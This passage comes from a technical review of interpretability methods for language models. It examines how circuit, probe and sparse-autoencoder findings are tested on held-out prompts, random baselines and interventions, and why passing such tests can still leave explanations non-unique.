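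The count of successful transfers may be too high, because a circuit fails only if its score is too low. Qwen's circuit for eight objects scored 1.98 on prompts with two objects, nearly twice the full model's effect, and passed. The original IOI circuit, which scored 2.59 on TripleIO prompts, would probably pass by the same rule. A stricter rule would limit how far a score can be from 1 in either direction.

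### One circuit for two tasks

A search can also merge separate mechanisms without lowering the faithfulness score. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama on a discovery set that was half addition and half entity binding, then tested the circuit on each task separately.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
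| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit looks like the addition and entity-binding circuits joined together. It performs as well on each task as that task's own circuit, although neither single-task circuit works on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

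In all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG, the mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks. In GPT-2 small, IOI prompts had to make up only 30% of the discovery set for the mixed circuit to reach 88% of a dedicated circuit's score on IOI. With the older method, edge attribution patching, the same pattern appeared in seven of nine cases. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for addition alone.

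A researcher could easily fail to notice that a set of IOI prompts contains two kinds. A random split puts both kinds in the discovery set and the test set, so a circuit that merges the edges used for each kind passes, and it would also score well on each kind separately. Its edges would be enough for the task, but the result wouldn't show that the model has a single mechanism for it. To test that, the researcher has to search for a circuit on each kind separately and try each circuit on the other kind. They could also remove the edges that belong to only one of the two circuits and check whether performance drops on both kinds of prompt.

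### Tracing every prompt separately

Researchers can look for such differences by tracing a circuit for each prompt before any averaging. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) does this with ACC++, a method that needs one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. ACC++ starts from attention heads that directly affect the answer's logit. For each pair of words that such a head connects, it splits the output of every earlier component into pieces along directions that the head can read. It then removes the most important pieces, one by one, until the head's attention drops below a threshold. The removed pieces are the *signals* that made the head attend there, and the method repeats these steps for the heads that sent them.

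Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders, then grouped the circuits by overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by whether the recipient or the giver comes first, and the wording hardly mattered. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small clusters, grouped by wording. The right templates to hold out therefore depend on the model, so a researcher who reuses a test design on another model may hold out the wrong templates.

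Low overlap alone is weak evidence of different mechanisms, as the copying circuits in the previous section showed, but here the signals also differ. In GPT-2 small, the same head copies the name to the output in both orders, yet its inputs point in roughly opposite directions. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark that name with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, the copying head relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

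Independent results from Rai and colleagues partly agree. In GPT-2 small, their circuit for recipient-first prompts scored 0.52 on giver-first prompts, while the circuit found on giver-first prompts scored 0.85. When they patched every edge directly instead of estimating its effect, the scores were 0.54 and 0.94. The giver-first circuit did transfer to recipient-first prompts, so the two orders may have more in common than the clean split suggests.

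Franco and colleagues clustered only prompts that they had already traced and that the model had answered correctly. They summarise each cluster by its most typical circuit, which is a reasonable hypothesis about new prompts of that kind. To test it, a researcher could write new prompts, predict from the name order which cluster each will join, and trace them. The labels also need testing, since a language model both wrote and judged them. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, and 31% in the larger Gemma 2 2B, had a label that did significantly better on the signal's strongest examples than on random text.

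Franco and colleagues also traced IOI prompts in four languages. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Languages that linguists consider closely related had more similar circuits, but the researchers call this result suggestive because it rests on only six pairs of languages.

### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts first, then searching for one circuit per group. They score every edge on every prompt, reduce each prompt's list of important edges to 20 numbers, and cluster the prompts with a standard method.

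This worked well on mixtures of different tasks, where every cluster contained prompts from only one task. It also worked fairly well on the seven pairs of versions whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. All of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts were in clusters made up mostly of one version. For four of the seven pairs, the clusters' circuits clearly worked on different versions, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups of the same prompts showed a boundary between versions for two of the seven pairs.

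For the other 95% of pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also told the method how many versions each mixture contained, because it otherwise split the prompts into too many groups. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know that number. The method can therefore find large differences that a researcher missed, but a failure to find groups is poor evidence that there is only one mechanism.

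Grouping also complicates a held-out test, since the researcher needs a rule for matching new prompts to circuits. Rai and colleagues leave this problem open. They check coverage by scoring each held-out prompt with whichever circuit does best on it, but this measure improves as the number of circuits grows, even if the groups are meaningless. For a fair test, the researcher would choose a rule that doesn't depend on the circuits' scores, such as "use circuit A if the recipient comes first", and freeze it along with the circuits.

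### Whether a task has a circuit at all

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They took 1,000 prompts for a task, in many templates, and found a circuit for each prompt separately. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, though circuits within a group overlapped substantially. They report that circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and on the other two tasks, IOI and greater-than. They argue that since people can phrase a task in countless ways, it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers all of it, and nobody can be sure how changing a known circuit will affect prompts in an unseen template. In one example, they patched a circuit chosen to encourage plural verbs on one prompt, and on another prompt the patch encouraged singular verbs.

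The evidence that the two groups' circuits use different edges is strong, but edge overlap doesn't show whether one group's circuit would work on the other group's prompts. When Makou and colleagues repeated part of their word-frequency experiment on subject-verb agreement, the edges specific to one frequency band again helped on every band. They changed the words but not the templates, so their result doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues. But since edges specific to one band can help on the others, Wu and colleagues would need transfer tests like Rai and colleagues' to establish that the mechanisms differ.

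The argument from countless templates also has a gap, because many templates can share a circuit. In Wu and colleagues' example, all of the templates fell into two groups. No finite test can show that a circuit works on every possible wording, but that is true of any general claim. A researcher can still show that a circuit works on at least 95% of the wordings people actually use by testing it on a random sample of them, although such a sample is hard to get.

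Wu and colleagues hoped that sparse models, whose training forces most weights to zero, might use one circuit for all templates. As the weights became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, and for one of the tasks the increase was similar, so the model may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

They also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This definition could help researchers find which prompts belong together, but it is a poor basis for a test. If a circuit failed on a new prompt, that prompt would by definition not belong to the task, so the claim about the circuit could never be wrong. As with grouping, the researcher needs a way to tell which prompts belong to the task without running the circuit on them.

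### Circuits and the model's own mistakes

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats changes in the circuit as information about the model. If a model has learned a general method for a task, it should use similar circuits on all of the task's subtasks. Sun keeps the score of every edge instead of choosing a cutoff, and uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare the edge rankings for two subtasks.

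Sun divided addition problems for Gemma 2 2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families. Problems with the longer number first were in a different family from problems with the longer number second, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Swapping the operands also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. The number of families depends on the threshold, though. At 0.4 there was only one, and near 1 every subtask formed its own family.

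A model should sometimes use different circuits for similar prompts. When a logical expression contains both "not" and "and", adding parentheses can change its value, so a model should process the two forms differently. The small model phi-1.5 used different circuits for them, and its performance held steady. When an expression contains only "not", parentheses never change its value, but phi-1.5 still used different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them.

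These cases suggest that a circuit's failure on some prompts can point to a real weakness in the model, but it doesn't always. In Rai and colleagues' data, Llama answered all of the named and lettered IOI prompts correctly, yet neither circuit transferred to the other version. The two studies measure different things, since Sun compares rankings of all edges and Rai and colleagues test the top 5%. Still, a model can evidently do a task reliably in two ways. A failed transfer is a reason to check the model's accuracy on the new prompts, but it can't replace that check.

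### What an attribution graph asserts

Anthropic's *attribution graphs* avoid the problem of templates by describing how a model handles one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trains a single cross-layer transcoder for all of a model's MLP layers, then runs the model with the transcoder's features in place of those layers. For an 18-layer test model, this *replacement model* predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts.

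To study a particular prompt, they correct the replacement model's errors on that prompt and fix its attention patterns to the ones the original model used. It now gives exactly the original's output. The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t),

where a_s is the activation of s on this prompt and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. The researchers then prune the graph, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

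The errors, activations and attention patterns come from one prompt, so the graph applies only to that prompt. An exact match on that prompt doesn't prove that the graph shows the model's mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the graph to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. To test the mechanism, researchers have to change some features in the original model and see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

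*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to lead to "Austin". A more direct path also links Dallas to the answer. The researchers conclude that on this prompt the model worked out the state first and also made some use of the shortcut.

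This is a claim about cause and effect in one computation. It implies, for example, that the model would have given a different capital if California had replaced Texas at the intermediate step. Whether that is true doesn't depend on other prompts, so the claim has no sampling error. But the label "Texas" does depend on other text, because the researchers named those features after reading examples that activate them. If the features respond to the American South in general, the explanation changes. The labels in a single-prompt claim therefore still need testing on held-out text.

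### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Held-out interventions can test a claim about a single prompt, much as held-out prompts test a general claim. The researcher writes down what the graph implies for an experiment nobody has run, then runs it. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups of features before they measured the effects of interventions. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

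Almost any damage to the model could make "Austin" less likely, so a drop in its probability is weak evidence for the circuit. Getting "Sacramento" is stronger evidence, because it is one of many thousands of possible tokens and the prompt never mentions California. The experimental procedure also guarantees some agreement with the graph. It holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer always match. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence, because the procedure doesn't guarantee that those will match.

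The strength of the intervention also leaves room for selection, because a researcher can increase it until the expected word appears. Lindsey and colleagues had to use larger changes for some of their swaps, particularly when the new features didn't represent a U.S. state. It would be better to choose the strength in advance, or to choose a range in advance and report the result at every value tested. Researchers should also make changes of the same size to unrelated features for comparison, and their plan should state which outcome would count against the graph.

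Fixing the predictions in advance matters more when researchers search many prompts for a good case. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a search through the graphs of 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. A language model rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers reviewed the top ten and found two interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many river features were active although the snippet never mentions water. Further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so the paper suggests that the model was planning ahead.

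The model may well have been planning, but a search like this also favours coincidences. If irrelevant features happened to fit a good story in just 1% of graphs, 1,000 snippets would contain about ten such cases. An intervention can distinguish planning from coincidence, as long as its result wasn't used to choose the case. If the model was planning, suppressing the river features should make "Fork" less likely and leave continuations unrelated to rivers mostly unaffected.

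### When the wording requires new prompts

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and acknowledge that the sample is biased. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases therefore can't show how common a mechanism is, but one well-tested case is enough to show that it exists.

Yet the same paper's introduction describes the model as one that "routinely" uses several reasoning steps in its head. That is a claim about frequency, and a few successful cases can't establish it. Small changes in wording can change the evidence a claim requires:

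| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| On the Dallas prompt, the model worked out the state first | Interventions on that prompt, predicted in advance |
| The model can work out the state first | At least one prompt that passes such a test |
| It works out the state first when asked for a capital in this way | Prompts about cities in other states, perhaps one for each of the 50 |
| It routinely reasons in several steps | A random sample of questions that need several steps, with failures and unclear cases counted |

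In the same paper's work on poetry, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit". Features for that word were active before the model began the last line, and changing them changed the ending. This supports the claim that the model can plan a rhyme. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated, and they can't tell whether the model improvised the other rhymes or the transcoder lacked features for the planned words. The broader claim that "the model plans its rhymes" would therefore need a qualification, even before anyone tests it on new poems.

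Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows a distinction from psychology. *Idiographic* research describes an individual case, while *nomothetic* research looks for general laws and so needs a sample that represents some population. Trott is mainly concerned with whether findings about one model hold for others, and argues that researchers lack clear principles for deciding what counts as a representative sample of models. A footnote mentions prompts as a further dimension. The population for a circuit claim therefore includes at least a set of models and a set of prompts, and most of the studies above can support claims only about the models they tested.

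Some researchers extend single-prompt methods by combining several phrasings. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps a fact the same, varies the wording over m prompts, and discards features that change in different directions on different prompts. It then combines each remaining feature's scores Φ(p) as

((1/m) Σ Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

With ρ = ½, the formula favours features that matter on many phrasings, and with ρ = 2 it favours those that matter a lot on a few. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 3 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. The first feature's combined score is 1 for both values of ρ. The second's is about 0.19 with ρ = ½ and 1.5 with ρ = 2, so changing ρ reverses their order. A claim about how the model recalls the fact in general requires the lower value. Because the researcher also used these phrasings to help choose the features, confirming the result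 requires new phrasings.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs from 100 prompts for each concept, such as toxicity or sentiment. The graphs differ at the periphery but share a core, and the features that best predict a probe's output appear in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The paper takes this core to be the common mechanism. But a random feature is a weak baseline, because most features are inactive on any given prompt. The recurrence was strongest for toxicity and sentiment, where a few features for specific words accounted for it. Prompts that express the same sentiment without those words would show whether the core represents the concept or only its usual vocabulary.

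## What a pass on held-out prompts does not show

A finding that holds on new prompts, including reworded ones, is unlikely to be an accident of the discovery set, but it can still be misleading. A probe may classify new text using information that an untrained network would also contain, and a circuit may keep its score on new prompts even though a very different circuit would have scored just as well. In these cases the researcher needs another kind of comparison, such as an untrained network, an ablation or a rival circuit, rather than more prompts.

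### Random networks can pass too

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained BERT model with random weights. They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens and trained a linear probe to separate positive from negative sentences. The probe did better than chance in cross-validation.

The probe really can predict the sentiment of new sentences, whereas the dead salmon's apparent brain activity in the scanner vanished after a correction for the number of tests. An untrained BERT gives each word a random list of numbers, but a word like "awful" gets the same list every time. The layers scramble these lists without erasing them, so a sentence's average activation still depends on which words it contains. The words themselves carry the information about sentiment. The probe learns which way words like "awful"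 and "boring" shift the average, and they shift it the same way in new sentences.

To check for this, a researcher can repeat the analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. If k out of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

Méloux and colleagues compared a trained BERT with random networks (B = 20) on 1,000 review sentences. Every layer of the trained model clearly beat random guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks. When they probed for parts of speech instead, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks.

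The test is strict because it uses only 20 random networks. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer fails at the 0.05 level if even one random network matches it. Correcting for 12 layers would take at least 239 random networks. BERT may well represent sentiment in its later layers, where its advantage over the random networks was growing. The result shows only that beating random guessing is not evidence that it does.

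The choice of which weights to randomise also matters. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places. For the baseline, they kept the model's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone carried some geographical information, but the trained model's final layers carried clearly more than the randomised ones. This comparison isolates what the trained layers add, whereas randomising every weight would have measured the effect of training as a whole.

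In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. In some SAEs, the encoder kept its random starting values, so training could affect which text activates a latent only by changing the threshold. In others, the decoder kept its random starting values, so each latent's direction stayed random. In a third version, training could change the directions but had to keep their cosine similarity to the random starting point at 0.8 or above. These SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones on latent interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with individual latents (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

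The third version is not fully random, because a direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction the SAE has learned. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The language model was also fully trained in every case. So the comparison doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing, but it shows that a good label score is weak evidence that training found the right directions.

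Korznikov and colleagues found more direct evidence for this using artificial activations, which they generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Testing on fresh samples from the same source would not have revealed the missing features, because an SAE can reconstruct most of the variance without them.

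### Features that predict but have no effect

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often features that predict a concept also influence the output. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They used different text for training the SAEs, labeling the latents and testing the latents' effects.

They labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active. Suppose the next word is "Monday" 2% of the time when a latent is active and 0.1% of the time overall. Its *enrichment* is then 20. For each layer, they took the 150 most enriched latents, removed each one's contribution from the residual stream, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. A latent had support if the loss on its own token rose and

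(ΔL_own − ΔL_other) / SE > 1.96.

Here ΔL_own is the rise in loss where the labelled token comes next, ΔL_other is the rise everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference. So removing the "Monday" latent must damage predictions of "Monday" more than it damages other predictions.

Of the 405 strongly enriched latents with enough data, 45% showed a specific effect, compared with 0.5% of similarly active control latents. Strongly enriched latents were therefore much more likely to show a specific effect, but more than half of them did not.

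Both figures need some care. The researchers tested each control on the other latent's token, where the control was probably inactive most of the time, so removing it could hardly have much effect. Latents that are active in the same places but have different labels would have been a harder comparison. The 45% may be too low. When the researchers switched latents on where they are normally inactive, 65% had the expected effect, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. They also tried the ablation test on directions constructed to influence a given token. It detected 90% of these in Pythia-160M, but in Pythia-410M the directions often had the wrong effect, so the researchers could not establish how sensitive the test is in that model.

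### Why observation alone can't settle the effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives a mathematical reason why a probe can pass on held-out prompts without identifying what causes the output. Suppose two of a model's activations, h₁ and h₂, are equal on every prompt, and the output depends only on h₂. A probe that reads h₁ will predict the output perfectly, including on held-out prompts. Its weight implies that raising h₁ by 1 would raise the output by 1, but raising h₁ would not change the output.

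The general argument has four steps:

1. Run any set of prompts and record the activations h and the outputs F(h). Every correlation, probe weight and test statistic depends only on these records.
2. Find a direction ζ in which the activations never vary across the prompts. In the example, this is the direction in which h₁ and h₂ move apart.
3. Construct a second function, F′(h) = F(h) + ζ · (h − h₀), where h₀ is the activation on one of the prompts. The added term is zero on every prompt, so F′ fits the records exactly as well as F.
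4. Now make an edit Δ, such as an ablation, that moves the activations partly along ζ. Its effects under F and F′ differ by ζ · Δ, which can be any number, because ζ can have any length and either sign.

The records therefore fit an effect of any size in either direction. New prompts help only if they make the activations vary along ζ.

How often this happens depends on the prompts. The study analysed prompts in groups of at most 11, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions out of thousands, so a typical edit lay almost entirely outside those ten. Activations from a large, varied set of prompts might vary in every direction, and the proof would then no longer apply. But if h₁ and h₂ were almost always equal, a researcher would still need an enormous number of prompts to tell their effects apart.

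Interpretability researchers can avoid the problem because they have the network itself. As in edge attribution patching, they can use the gradient ∇F to estimate the effect of an edit before making it. The paper calls this estimate the *intervention attribution*:

α = average over prompts of Δ(h) · ∇F(h).

The researchers compared these gradient estimates with linear probes in four language models, on prompts they had not used to choose the latents. Among single-latent ablations that changed the output, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and probes in 17% to 35%.

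Guessing would get about half of the predictions right, so the probes appear to do worse than chance. Part of the reason is the scoring, which counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probes read only the last token's activations, and many of the latents were active only on earlier tokens, so the probes predicted that removing those latents would change nothing. A probe can also be wrong because the activation it reads usually changes along with related ones, while an edit changes that activation alone. A straight line fitted to the outputs of different prompts may also have a different slope from the model's response on any one prompt.

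The gradient estimate matched small edits almost exactly, but at five times a latent's highest observed activation it was off by more than half for most latents. Researchers can therefore use gradients to shortlist latents, but should then run the ablation they intend to make a claim about. A large effect also may not be specific to the prediction being studied, because removing a latent that the model needs for all text would change the answer to almost any question. Researchers therefore still need the comparison with other predictions in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*.

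### An effect that has nothing to do with the question

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a group of neurons that passed a held-out ablation test without carrying any detectable information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities, and Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal most reduced the model's preference for the right answer. Setting them to zero cut this preference by 27%, while removing 12 random neurons made no difference. On ten new questions, removing the selected neurons cut it by 24%.

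These neurons don't seem to store or retrieve capitals, although someone could easily conclude that they do. When Yavuz replaced their activations with the values they take on other capital questions, instead of zeros, the model's preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around values of about 2.5. The model relies on this almost constant signal, but the signal doesn't help it choose between Paris and Stockholm.

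Testing on new questions couldn't reveal that the neurons supplied a constant signal rather than the answer, because the model needs that signal for every question. Comparing them with random neurons didn't help either, because most neurons matter very little. The informative test was to replace the neurons' activations with their values from a different question. If the neurons carry the answer, this should disturb it.

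### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers often choose between circuits by their faithfulness on held-out prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests whether this picks the circuit that best reproduces the model's answers. It scores each circuit in two ways, on separate sets of 100 prompts not used in the search. Faithfulness is the similarity between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's. Behaviour is, for most tasks, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. A pair of circuits is *misranked* if the more faithful circuit scores lower on behaviour.

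The researchers compared only circuits of equal size, found by the same method for the same task. The four tasks came from published circuit studies and included IOI and greater-than. The table shows how often ranking by faithfulness put a pair in the wrong order. The figures in brackets are the average loss in behaviour, in percentage points. For the middle column, the researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts, and for the last column they replaced them with zeros. They always measured behaviour with values from other prompts.

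| Search method | Values from other prompts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The losses in the middle column are small. With 100 test prompts, a circuit that matches the model 98% of the time has a standard error of 1.4 points, so some of these pairs may not differ at all. The two scores also measure different things, since a slight change in probabilities can flip a close decision while a larger change elsewhere doesn't change the answer. The results with zeros are more worrying. In a separate experiment with altered versions of the published greater-than circuit, faithfulness measured with zeros misranked 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 26 points.

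The researchers attribute misranking partly to *context distortion*. Components inside a circuit still receive some of the outside signals that the researchers replace. If an attention head normally receives steady input from an excluded MLP, replacing that input with the MLP's output on an unrelated prompt may make the head attend to the wrong word. A circuit can score well because such replacements happen to have little effect on its components, even if another circuit better reproduces the model's answers. The IOI circuit that did better than GPT-2 small on prompts with extra repeated names had a similar problem, because the ablation removed evidence that the full model uses.

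To test this explanation, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the excluded signals to their normal values, without changing either circuit. They tried up to 50 combinations of signals per pair on one set of prompts, then checked the successful ones on another. In 96 of the 100 pairs, faithfulness ranked the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts after at least one restoration. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded signals was enough.

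This shows that the choice of replacement signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because 50 attempts might flip many close rankings in either direction. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoration makes a correct ranking wrong. The behaviour score also comes from circuits with replaced signals, so "better" means better under one kind of replacement.

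Restoring signals can't be used to score circuits, because the restored signals may contain the answer. Until there is a better method, researchers can compare circuits on their answers as well as their faithfulness, using more than one kind of replacement. If the ranking changes, the claim that one circuit is the better explanation depends on the choice of measurement.

### Many perfect explanations of one network

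Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each could be read as a sequence of logical operations in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

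They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is on, but not both. The other checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and accepts if either is true. For each algorithm, they looked for neurons whose activations could represent its intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing those activations always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

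XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise that the researchers added, so no held-out prompt could decide between these explanations. The interventions didn't decide between them either. Statisticians would call the explanation not *identifiable*, meaning that no amount of the available evidence could single it out.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Many of these are probably near-duplicates, since a perfect circuit stays perfect when a connection with no effect is added. But the two XOR algorithms are different accounts of what the network does. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. A language model has to do far more with its neurons, so its explanations may be more constrained,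 but Méloux and colleagues argue that this still has to be shown.

Yavuz looked for the same problem in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions had two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba") to the final answer ("Scar"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed it in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

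These subsets are enough to divert the model from its answer, which is easier than producing the answer. A researcher who had found only one of them might still have described those few neurons as the place where the model represents Simba. The subset would have passed the causal test, and its score would not have indicated that another existed. Researchers can check for others by excluding the neurons already found and searching again.

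### How much depends on the analyst

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much a conclusion about one circuit depends on the researcher's choices. The EU AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible descriptions. The study followed a pre-registered plan and used GPT-2 small, the IOI task and settings from published software. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of how many components it uses and whether they are mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

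Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common (28%) was that it depends on a few components in late layers.

The table shows how much disagreement remained when Mahale compared only combinations that shared a particular choice.

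| Choice held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Score used to evaluate the circuit | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold for the circuit's size | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

The seed, which determined the prompts the analyst drew, made almost no difference. A fresh sample of prompts would therefore have addressed the smallest source of disagreement on the list. Two analysts could each fix every setting in advance, pass a held-out test, and still reach different conclusions because they chose different reasonable settings.

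The 73.2% still overstates how much competent analysts would disagree, because the statement includes circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of the same size, disagreement fell to 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges, so the circuits contain information about the model. But most of the same-size pairs were at the extremes. About half were circuits of 10 edges, and over a third were circuits of 10,000. The circuits of 10,000 edges all produced the same statement, as did random sets of that size. Among same-size circuits of 500 to 2,000 edges, disagreement was 43% to 57%.

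The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names. Most researchers would reject such a circuit after a simple test of its accuracy on held-out prompts. Excluding circuits that fail this test would give a better estimate of how much analysts disagree about working circuits.

Mahale also disputes the view, supported by Makou and colleagues' evidence from Pythia models, that different circuits are interchangeable. Two of Mahale's circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. A low kappa is unsurprising for the smallest circuits because they don't do the task. For the most accurate circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, it means that their rare mistakes fall on different prompts. These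 circuits still agree on about 92% of prompts, so the two studies conflict less than Mahale suggests.

The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale has not yet run a planned replication on Pythia-160M. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit that met the threshold, and one way of scoring circuits supplied 52% of the combinations that did. The exact percentage is therefore unlikely to carry over to other models. Researchers can still use the method on those models by repeating an analysis with several reasonable settings and reporting how often the conclusion stays the same. Mahale proposes accepting a statement for official documentation only if a fixed share of settings, such as 80%, lead to it. The highest share in this study was 73%, for a very coarse statement with only two possible versions, and all the other statements were far below 80%.

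### Whether prediction and control are enough

Lin and Liu write, "Validation is not identification." A good faithfulness score or a successful ablation shows that an intervention changed the output. Concluding that the proposed mechanism is responsible requires further assumptions, such as that patching didn't activate a normally dormant pathway. Lin and Liu want papers that make causal claims to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false. For the IOI circuit, one such assumption would be that the circuit contains every pathway that matters.

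None of the ten papers they read had a section on these assumptions. They report the same result for another 30 papers, but the two coders in that audit saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title, where no such section could appear. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26). The audits are therefore poor evidence of how common the omission is, though the logical point doesn't depend on them.

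The usual reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control what the model does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and compare it to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They also describe a dispute in which one group of researchers warned that patching can work through dormant pathways, and another replied that their explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model, whichever pathway was involved.

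A held-out test is the right evidence for someone who wants to predict which name GPT-2 will choose. They can accept any circuit that predicts well on the relevant prompts, even if a second circuit works equally well.

Showing that a circuit is faithful on held-out prompts is not enough to control the model's behavior. Suppose an engineer finds a circuit that lets a model write malware and deletes it. If another circuit can produce the same behavior, the model will still write malware, even if the original finding passed every faithfulness test on new prompts. Those tests check whether the circuit is sufficient for the behavior, but deleting it removes the ability only if it is also necessary. The direct test of necessity is to remove the circuit from the full model and check, on held-out requests, whether the ability is gone.

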